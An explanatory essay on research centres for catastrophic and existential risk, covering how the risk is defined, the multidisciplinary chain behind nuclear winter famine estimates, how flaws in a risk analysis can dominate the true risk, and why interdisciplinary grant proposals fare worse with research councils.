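# Research centres for catastrophic risk and the problem of organising work across disciplines

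## What catastrophic risk centres are and where they came from

A catastrophic risk centre is a research organisation that studies hazards that could kill a large share of humanity or cause its extinction, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and the failure or misuse of powerful new technologies. Few such centres exist. The two best known developed within the universities of Oxford and Cambridge after 2005, and others are independent non-profits.

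### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills a significant fraction of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide. A severe influenza pandemic is the usual example. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a catastrophe of similar magnitude, such as a permanent global collapse. The impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across would probably qualify. Parson (2007) estimates in *The Big One* that such an impact happens once every 50 to 100 million years, and expects the fire, shockwave, tsunamis and years of blocked sunlight to kill most or all people. Most writers treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risks, and some call the study of both "existential risk studies".

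Researchers' thresholds for a "significant fraction" differ by a factor of about 200. In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković set theirs at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's page for their book, a flu pandemic can meet this threshold, but a major earthquake that kills 10,000 people does not. Sundaram and Mani (2025) describe later thresholds in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster risk office. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation proposed the loss of 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues raised this to 25 per cent, or about two billion people, and added severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

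The choice of definition changes which past events count. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on the upper estimates that Sundaram and Mani cite, so it may pass the threshold of 10 million deaths but falls far short of 10 per cent of humanity. Even the 1918 influenza, at the highest estimate of 100 million dead, killed only 5.4 per cent. Kemp and colleagues chose 25 per cent because they wanted a category without historical precedent, and they thought the Black Death might have killed 10 per cent. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh used no death threshold and defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system. That seems closer to what people fear, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance what the limit of resilience is.

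The dispute over how to define existential risk is about values. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, included any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition covers the "crunch", one of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster, in which people go on living but never develop into something beyond present-day humanity. Someone who does not want humanity to develop in that way has little reason to call such a future a catastrophe. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field by Beard and Torres (2024), describes a rival definition from Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, for whom an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Their test case was a global tyranny that oppresses people for a long time and then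 collapses. Bostrom's definition excludes this case because humanity's potential survives, even though a great deal of value is lost. Sundaram and Mani avoid the dispute by limiting their definition to extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

These disputes probably matter less to a centre's daily work than the amount of writing on them suggests, because nearly every list of catastrophic risks includes nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, large volcanic eruptions, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies.

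### How a university is built

Universities divide their work into disciplines, which are branches of research with their own departments, journals, training and standards of good work. A physicist trains under physicists, publishes in journals where other physicists judge the papers, and is hired by a committee made up mostly of physicists. The department (often called a "faculty" at some universities, including Oxford) teaches the students. Fees, endowments and public money pay for its permanent posts.

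Many researchers never hold a permanent post. They work in fixed-term posts, which end when a contract or grant ends. The typical fixed-term researcher is a postdoctoral researcher, or postdoc, who has finished a doctorate and works for two or three years on funding that somebody else won for a particular project.

A research centre gathers people around a topic that may span several departments. It usually has few or no permanent posts and depends on grants and gifts. Often it is not a separate legal entity, so a host faculty employs the staff, administers the money and applies its own rules on hiring and spending. If the grants end, the centre shrinks or closes, while the departments carry on teaching.

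### From the atomic scientists to Bostrom's paper

Organised concern about human extinction began with people who had built the atomic bomb. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Two years later the magazine introduced the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its editors think the world is to destruction. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent figures warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss nuclear arms and world affairs, followed in 1957.

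The concerned scientists mainly wanted to alert politicians and the public, though some of their research crossed disciplines. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs by throwing dust into the stratosphere and blocking sunlight. Beard and Torres say this hypothesis helped to spur work on "nuclear winter", the idea that soot from cities burning after a nuclear war could also block sunlight. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four co-authors published a model of it in *Science* in 1983, and this work changed what scientists expected a nuclear war to do. Beard and Torres still find the concerned scientists' reasoning rather simple, because it tended to follow a single causal chain from war to firestorm to soot to famine.

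By the early 2000s, worries about catastrophe had grown to include artificial intelligence, biological weapons, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, surveyed them in *Our Final Century* (2003) and gave civilisation perhaps a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next hundred years. The estimate got attention, although Beard and Torres think it has little scientific value.

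The field itself has been dated to Bostrom's 2002 paper. Earlier writers had mostly taken one threat at a time, but Bostrom grouped the threats together, sorted them by outcome, and argued that they share features which make ordinary risk management unworkable. The paper began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit interested in nanotechnology, rather than in any department's research programme, though Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when it appeared. In a post on the institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, Bostrom wondered whether the paper might become one of the institute's white papers.

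### Posner's proposals

Richard Posner, a judge on the US Court of Appeals and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, set out the first detailed plan for new institutions in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. In its chapter on reform, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he argued that reducing these risks could not be left to scientists, and that law and the social sciences, with the partial exception of economics, were contributing very little.

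Posner himself used cost-benefit analysis, which relies heavily on other disciplines, as one worked example shows. A particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States had raised a remote worry that a collision might produce a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) sets out the calculation. Building and running the collider cost $1.7 billion, against benefits of $2.1 billion. Posner valued human extinction at a loss of $600 trillion and assumed, for the sake of argument, that its chance was one in ten million per year. That gives an expected loss of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting. Adding this loss raises the total cost to $2.2 billion, which exceeds the benefits, so by this calculation the collider should close.

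Posner's result depends on the assumed risk of one in ten million. Parson reports that a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had put the risk at no more than 1 in 500 million per year, while Brookhaven's own team had put its main upper bound at 1 in 500,000. CERN's figure would reduce Posner's expected loss over ten years to about $10 million, and the collider would stay open. Brookhaven's would give a loss of about $10 billion. Both figures are upper bounds, so the true risk may be far lower. An economist can calculate the expected loss but needs physicists to narrow the range of risk estimates.

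Reviews of the book give a fairly full list of the reforms it proposed:

- A science court. In Stone's account, judges with training in a physical science would hear cases without a jury, and would discuss the evidence around a table with neutrally chosen scientists.
- A "Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response", a name that the Complete Review's *Catastrophe* records. Joseph St. Cyr (2006), reviewing the book in the *Natural Resources Journal*, describes it as a place where several disciplines and professions would work on risk together.
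- An international environmental protection agency, probably under the United Nations, and an international agency against bioweapons, inside either the World Health Organization or Interpol.
- A federal board with the power to forbid certain scientific research, and a catastrophic-risk review of future projects.
- Proficiency in a natural science for law students, and limits on the advanced study of science in the United States by some foreigners.

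Stone notes that Posner meant all this for discussion, not immediate action. Critics were hard on it anyway. A review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) accuses Posner of contempt for democratic politics and an addiction to rule by experts. Parson found the common framework too rough to be of much use, with a threshold for "catastrophe" that ranged from a 20 per cent loss of world output to the destruction of the Earth. Parson still thought the book did a real service by drawing attention to the risks.

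The objection most relevant to research centres came from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, Fischhoff (2005) found that Posner's conclusions about human judgement often did not match the psychological literature, and that his book gave equal weight to sources of very different quality. Fischhoff suggested, charitably, that Posner may have attempted something beyond any one person, which is to understand another field fully without an apprenticeship in it. Posner read widely but, writing alone, still got a neighbouring discipline partly wrong, which is a decent argument for the sort of centre he proposed.

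### The 2008 conference and the first centres

In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, and Oxford University Press published the next major book on the subject, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. Baum (2009), reviewing it, counted 25 authors across 22 chapters, whereas the earlier works had each been written by one person. Posner contributed a chapter on public policy. The Future of Humanity Institute gave two reasons for treating such different hazards as one field. The first was that some share a mechanism, as asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere. The second was that attention is scarce and mitigation costly, so somebody has to compare the risks. An edited volume allows only limited comparison, because each specialist can write a chapter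 without engaging with anyone else's methods. Sustained comparison needs people who work together for years, and four organisations set out to employ them or bring them together.

**The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)** opened at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, with Bostrom as founder and director. James Martin provided the initial money through a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford that bore his name. FHI brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. It closed in 2024.

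**The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI)** was founded in 2011 by Seth Baum, the risk researcher who reviewed the Oxford volume. It is a small American think tank outside any university. It aims to work across all the major risks, but it acknowledged in its plans for 2019 that its choice of projects depends partly on what it can get funded.

**The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)** was founded at Cambridge in 2012 by Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to CSER's *About us*, the first postdocs started only in September 2015, and the full-time team later grew to fourteen. Since 2023 CSER has been part of a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity.

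**The Future of Life Institute (FLI)** is an American non-profit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and others. It is more a convener and funder than a research group. It organised influential conferences on artificial intelligence in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. It also helped to pay for CSER's first conference on catastrophic risk (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*).

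GCRI and FLI have no host faculty to satisfy, though they still draw on researchers trained at universities. FHI and CSER had to fit inside a university, which was difficult for FHI from the start. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, Sandberg (2024) recalls that academic funders prefer work with prestige, a track record, a clear target and "a clear disciplinary home", and that FHI began with none of these. In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so a candidate's work had to make sense to them as well, and staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to bring in money. A philosophy faculty is supposed to hire good philosophers, so these difficulties could arise without hostility from anyone at Oxford. But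 a catastrophic risk centre also needs physicists who can bound the odds of a strangelet, economists who can estimate the losses and psychologists who know how people misjudge both, and it has to find and keep them in an institution that hires, pays and judges people by discipline.

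## Why no single discipline can assess a catastrophic hazard

No university department teaches everything needed to estimate how many people would die in a famine after a nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities would dim the sun and harvests would fail far from the fighting, so many of the deaths might occur in countries that took no part in the war. Estimating the number requires knowing what each side would fire at, how well modern cities burn, how high the smoke would rise, how far the land would cool, how crops would respond and what governments would do with the remaining food.

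The best-known estimate comes from the environmental scientist Lili Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 linked a climate model to models of crops and fisheries. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of what might end humanity, repeats their headline figures: more than two billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The table gives four of their six scenarios. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.)

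| War | Weapons on cities | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
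| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

### From the weapons to the soot

The chain starts with military analysts and political scientists, who have to guess which weapons each side would use and where. They pass on the number of explosions and the size, location, height and season of each, but their expertise does not cover what would burn at each target.

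The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, is the fullest check on this step and the later ones. Its committee proposed baseline wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, plus a single explosion, but ran no models and did not estimate deaths. Xia's largest war has more than twice as many warheads as the committee's largest, and all of them hit cities. The committee also thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and wanted future scenarios to mix urban targets with others. Strikes on military sites in open country would presumably produce less soot. So 150 million tonnes of soot is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle, although the committee warned that the real number of explosions could be well above or below its baselines.

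Fire scientists take over from here. Roughly speaking, they have to multiply five quantities:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

The errors in these quantities also multiply. If, for illustration, each of the five quantities could be half or double its best estimate, the product could range from one thirty-second of the central figure to 32 times that figure. In practice some errors would cancel, but the published range is still wide. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, cite a 1990 estimate of 20 to 290 million tonnes of soot for a full war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and note that most later studies used 150 million as standard. The National Academies committee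 found that researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests, and that old city fires may be poor guides to new ones. Nobody knows how far firefighters could limit the spread, either.

The most bitter dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, predicted that much less soot would get that high than Xia's group assumes. Tarshish and Romps objected in 2022 that the Los Alamos simulation used a dry plume. Water vapour releases heat as it condenses, and the heat can carry smoke much higher. According to a comment in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the weapons laboratories also studied different questions,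 with Los Alamos asking whether a firestorm would form at all and Lawrence Livermore asking what the smoke would do if one did.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross clearly sympathises with the universities, but this split would be a reason for caution about either side's figures. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to a United Nations panel, reports that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code, and that critics have accused the university group of overly pessimistic assumptions. Jehn writes that estimates of how well cities burn range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

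### From the soot to the harvest

Climate scientists take the amount of soot as given and work out how it affects temperature, rain and sunlight. In the smallest war Xia models, the air over the world's cropland cools by up to 1.5°C, and in the largest by up to 14.8°C. (In the last ice age, the global average was about 5°C below today's.) The cooling lasts more than a decade.

This step is much less disputed. Ross reports that the studies largely agree on substantial cooling if a lot of soot gets high enough. But most of them rely on the same few simulations, so a run with an unrelated model is useful. Cheung and colleagues used a Canadian climate model, with 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot, and also found years of cooling. However, more than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and fell out within the first year, and with the smallest amount the world was about 0.4°C warmer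 in the first northern summer. They released the soot in January and Xia's group released it in May, so the season may explain part of the difference between their results. The Canadian model became unstable above about 40 million tonnes, so it cannot test the largest war.

Crop scientists estimate how the changed weather would affect harvests. In Xia's results, calories from the main crops fall by 7 per cent after the smallest war, by up to 50 per cent with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by around 90 per cent with 150 million. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) found that global declines of more than 5 per cent were rare between 1961 and 2023, so even the smallest of these falls would be unusual. Fish would not make up the difference, since the wild marine catch provides only about 0.5 per cent of the world's calories.

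Xia's group left several things out of the crop model, including pollinators, killing frosts and the extra ultraviolet light that would get through an ozone layer damaged by soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) begins to address the ultraviolet light by estimating extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Jehn adds that nobody has calibrated crop models for light as dim as a nuclear winter's. Trials in growth chambers are under way, but they will provide only a first data point. Farmers would also need factory-made fertiliser and pesticides. Jehn cites work suggesting that a shortage of these could cut production by up to 70 per cent, partly on top of the losses from cold and darkness. An agronomist can estimate crop yields without fertiliser, but an engineer or economist would have to assess whether farmers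 could get any.

### From the harvest to the deaths

Predicting what happens to the food next is a job for economists and political scientists, but Xia's group used assumptions instead. They assumed that international food trade stops completely, people eat all stored food in the first year, and half of the grain that now feeds livestock goes to humans. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it can, and the rest get nothing. The last column of the table is the number of people who get nothing. It is not really a forecast of deaths, because demographers and public health researchers would still have to subtract people the war had already killed and add deaths from disease, violence and displacement.

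The assumptions about food matter as much as the soot. With 47 million tonnes of soot and no trade, 2.5 billion people go without food. Xia's group also found that the same harvest could feed everyone if the world shared it equally, households wasted nothing and people ate all the crops now fed to animals. Nobody expects that much sharing, but the bombs, soot and weather are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how people behave.

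Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, did a similar exercise for 150 million tonnes of soot. They found that with no trade and no adaptation, the world could meet 15 per cent of its food needs, close to Xia's result. Rationing, less waste and feeding people before animals raise this to 51 per cent. Adding "resilient foods", such as seaweed, greenhouse crops and sugar made from wood, raises it to 68 per cent. Maintaining trade without resilient foods gives 69 per cent, and only the two together give enough for everyone, at 109 per cent. Rivers and colleagues left out hoarding, conflict and economic collapse, and they call their percentages an upper bound on survival. They and Jehn work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that develops the case for resilient foods, so it would be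 good for other groups to repeat the calculation.

Food trade would probably shrink after a global catastrophe but not stop. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) built a network model of who sells staple crops to whom, and cut each country's exports in proportion to its harvest. If a country's wheat harvest falls by 30 per cent, so do its wheat exports. With 37 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, most countries lose between half and all of their food imports, mainly because the big exporters are where the cold is worst. The model may be too optimistic, since a country that has lost a third of its harvest might well ban exports altogether. Something like this happened on a much smaller scale in the rice crisis of 2007–2008.

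In later work, Xia's estimate of five billion deaths therefore remains conditional on a very large attack on cities, a great deal of soot in the stratosphere, and a world that stops trading and adapts little. The National Academies committee judged the uncertainty greatest in the steps that deal with fire and human behaviour, and noted that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain. It also declined to rank its recommendations, partly because the problem involved so many disciplines and government agencies.

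### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, and the nearest natural tests are far smaller. Smoke from the forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 rose into the stratosphere and spread around the world, much as models of nuclear winter would predict. But it contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war Xia modelled. The worst outcomes necessarily have the least data. How far to trust a model that nobody can test at full scale is a question for the theory of knowledge, and the answer can change the risk estimate by orders of magnitude.

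Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, set out the problem in one formula. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe X if analysis A is sound. A safety report can give only this number, because it cannot account for the chance of an unnoticed mistake in its own argument. The reader wants P(X), the overall probability of the catastrophe, which also depends on how likely the analysis is to be flawed and how likely the catastrophe is if it is flawed.

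The paper gives an example with invented numbers. A report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The result is:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

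One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examined an influential analysis of the strangelet risk at Brookhaven, the collider in Posner's cost-benefit calculation. The analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the reported risk.

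The Brookhaven safety case had a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions of cosmic rays had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005 Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected for this and still put the risk at under one in a trillion per year. But the experts who judged the collider safe had missed the flaw, and the collider had already been running for five years.

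Ord and colleagues divide such failures into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a faulty theory, since nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954, had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. If Tarshish and Romps are right, the dry plume in the Los Alamos fire simulation is also an error of model.

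The formula's obvious weakness is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. If the reader in the example had chosen one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the final answer would have been about two in a billion, barely different from the report's figure. There is seldom any data to settle the choice, so it depends on expert judgement and the methods for combining it. Ord and colleagues admit that even rough values are hard to defend, and they use the formula mainly to show what people must believe to call a risk acceptable. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, and the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, somebody would then have to argue that the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues thought an interdisciplinary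 group would be essential for this work because it goes beyond theoretical physics.

Physicists have tended to answer with very small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who told the institute's conference on global catastrophic risks that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure like that can only be the probability of disaster assuming the argument behind it is sound.

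Doubt about an analysis can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but a reported risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. For nuclear winter, the correction can go either way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory reports a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe cooling after a large war. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysis is flawed, and even odds of severe cooling in that case, the risk rises to about 5 per cent. If a team instead reports that famine is nearly certain, the same kind of doubt should lower its figure.

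The best remedy is a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. Mangano and a colleague gave three arguments that black holes made at CERN would be safe. The first was that they would evaporate. The second was that stable black holes could be dangerous at the collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays only if they lost their electric charge quickly, which is unlikely. The third was that white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have lasted as long as they have if fast-growing black holes were possible. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. Research on nuclear famine is weaker in this respect. For example, Jehn and colleagues took the harvest losses for their trade model directly from Xia's results, so an error in those losses would carry over into the trade figures.

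### Two frameworks for joining the parts

Researchers who study ordinary disasters often split a risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Early work on global catastrophes tended to consider one large hazard at a time. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) credit Liu and colleagues (2018) and Kemp and colleagues (2022) with arguing that this field should use the same split. The hazard is the damaging event or process, such as soot and cold. Exposure is the people and things in its path, and vulnerability is how badly it harms them. Response is what people then do, which can reduce the harm, as rationing might, or add to it, as export bans might.

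New Zealand shows why it is useful to separate exposure from vulnerability. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional differences in catastrophic risk, notes that remote islands are unlikely to be direct targets in a nuclear war, and Xia's group found that New Zealand would lose less food than most countries. Its exposure is therefore low, but it is vulnerable to a collapse of trade because it depends on imported fuel and medicines, and it might have to respond to large numbers of refugees. A hospital pharmacist might therefore disagree with a climate scientist who called it one of the safest places on Earth.

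*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), by Avin, Wintle and colleagues at CSER, compares catastrophes by asking which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and which failures of prevention or mitigation allowed it. A critical system is one whose disturbance beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In the paper's asteroid example, people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid (a failure of mitigation), the impact raises dust that circles the globe (the spread mechanism), and the dust blocks sunlight until the food system (the critical system) breaks down. A 2024 reprint describes the paper as a framework for much of the centre's research.

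Only the failure of mitigation is unique to asteroids. Nuclear wars and super-eruptions share the other two parts, so a plan for growing food in the dark would help with all three hazards. Rivers and colleagues cite rough annual probabilities of 1 per cent for nuclear war, 0.01 per cent for a super-eruption and 0.0001 per cent for a large impact. Somebody who studied only asteroids might therefore reasonably conclude that emergency food was not worth the money, even though it might be once all three hazards were considered.

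Avin and colleagues also meant their scheme to work as an index of expertise, so that a government facing a new threat could see which disciplines it needed. They warn that critical systems and disciplines do not match one to one. Failures of prevention are especially hard to match to disciplines. They mention the Fukushima nuclear accident, where the same Japanese authorities had both promoted and supervised nuclear power, a problem that an engineer who inspected only the reactor would have missed.

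Both frameworks mainly help people avoid overlooking part of the problem, and neither produces a probability. The four-part split seems better for asking who would suffer in a given catastrophe and what might help them, while Avin's scheme is better for finding what different catastrophes have in common.

### The case for leaving it to specialists

One could still argue that specialists should each do their own part and publish the results for others to use, as mostly happens in science. Xia's crop model needed figures for temperature, rain and sunlight, and a crop scientist can use those without knowing much about soot.

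Asteroid detection is the best case for the view that one discipline can assess a catastrophic hazard, since sociologists and economists would add almost nothing to the work. Astronomers measure an asteroid's position and speed, then use a well-tested theory of gravity to calculate whether it will hit the Earth. Ord and colleagues treat asteroid impacts as unusually well understood for this reason. Publishing a forecast does not change an asteroid's course, and astronomers can check their methods against the many objects that miss. The results they pass on are also simple: an orbit, a size and a chance of impact.

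Detection is only the first part of the problem, however. If astronomers found a large asteroid on a collision course with Earth, engineers would have to deflect it, and governments would have to agree on who should try, who should pay and who should bear the risk of failure. If the attempt failed, dust from the impact would raise the same questions about crops, trade and hoarding as a nuclear war, and specialists could no longer work on the problem separately.

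The National Academies committee in effect proposed a better-organised version of the specialist approach to assessing nuclear war. It wants a series of projects in which several teams run their models on the same inputs and pass upper and lower bounds to the next group. This would probably help a great deal with the physical steps. An official panel can also bring the right people together for a few years, as the United Nations is doing for a report due in 2027.

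But specialists who pass results along a chain can still make mistakes where their fields meet. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because software from its contractor used imperial units where NASA's own software expected metric ones. The mistake was simple, but nobody caught it. Gaps between fields can also last because nobody is responsible for them. Jehn describes a recent study of how deep the ground would freeze after a nuclear war, which found that frost would probably disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Researchers had studied nuclear winter for some forty years before anyone looked at this, perhaps because climate scientists and water engineers do not usually think about each other's subjects.

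Findings at the end of the chain can also change the assumptions at its start. Ross describes an argument, dating back to Carl Sagan and now called "self-assured destruction", that a country could strike first, suffer no retaliation and still starve because of the smoke from its enemy's cities. If leaders believe this, they may fire fewer weapons, choose targets that burn less, or not attack. The military analysts would then have to revise their scenarios to account for the crop scientists' findings, and the calculation would have to begin again.

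## Where the money comes from and why it is hard to raise

A team that redoes its famine estimate every time the crop scientists surprise the military analysts has to stay together for years, and its members need salaries. For most academics the obvious source of money is a public research council, which chooses projects by peer review, meaning that other researchers judge each proposal. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) got most of its money elsewhere, from a philanthropist's school, an insurer and a foundation. It had some reason to look beyond the councils, because they mostly organise peer review by discipline.

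### How a proposal moves through a research council

Suppose a British centre asks for money to model the famine after a nuclear war, and the work is 35 per cent climate science, 25 per cent crop science, 25 per cent economics and politics, and 15 per cent engineering. The centre would apply to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that contains the country's seven discipline-based research councils.

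The centre must first choose a lead council. UKRI lets a project span several councils, but the lead council's subjects must cover at least 51 per cent of the work. No council covers that much of the famine project, so the centre has to cut some of the economics or describe it as something else. One applicant quoted in UKRI's *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (2026) had planned a project for about five years and never submitted it, because "it just didn't fit anywhere".

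Many applicants reshape their projects to fit the funding available. In 2023 UKRI opened a scheme for research that spans its councils. In a survey of 650 applicants, 41 per cent said that without the scheme they would have reworked their proposal for another of UKRI's applicant-led schemes (Davé, Martin and colleagues, 2026, technical annexes to the scheme's evaluation). Statistics on rejected proposals don't capture this loss, because a project narrowed to fit one council may well win a grant.

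The council then picks reviewers. According to *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026), British funders usually ask several experts to review and score a proposal, then convene a panel of different experts who use those scores to choose the winners. The famine proposal might go to a climate scientist, an agronomist and an economist. Each can judge one part, but much of the project's value depends on how the parts fit together, such as whether the trade model responds sensibly to the crop model, and none of the three is an expert on that. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, argues that researchers from single disciplines may be ill-equipped to assess how a proposal would integrate its parts. Davé, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in the full report on UKRI's special scheme, describe proposals that fall between the "cracks"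 of the disciplines, though they call some of the evidence for this anecdotal.

UKRI's panels score proposals from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 10 (exceptional). Suppose the climate scientist gives the famine proposal a 9, the agronomist gives it a 7 because the crop model is routine, and the economist gives it a 6 because the trade model is crude by the standards of economics. The average is 7.3, which is lower than that of a solid proposal in climate science alone that gets an 8 from each of its three reviewers. The famine project loses marks because specialists compare each part with the best work in their own field, although a routine crop model may be exactly what the project needs.

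Ranking can turn a small gap in scores into a rejection. At the final stage of UKRI's special scheme, proposals in the top bands typically had scores of 8 or 9, and those in the middle bands mostly had 6 or 7. In the first round, panels put 26.5 per cent of the final proposals in the top two bands and 21 per cent were funded, so a proposal with a 7 probably had little chance.

### How large the penalty is

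The best-known evidence that interdisciplinary proposals are funded less often comes from Australia. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The programme suits the question because it covers every academic field in one competition. Applicants choose from 1,238 research codes and state what percentage of the project falls under each. Bromham and colleagues used a formula for measuring biodiversity to turn these codes into a score, D, from 0 (a single field) to 1 (an even split between very distant fields). A project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

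The curve that best fits their data is:

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × D))

The chance of funding is 20.5 per cent when D is 0, 17.4 per cent when it is 0.5 and 14.7 per cent when it is 1. The chance fell as D rose in nearly every research field, and the fall remained after the team allowed for the year, the main field, the number of investigators and the type of university. They could not establish the cause. Reviewers may be biased against interdisciplinary projects or, as Bromham and colleagues accept, the projects may be worse on average.

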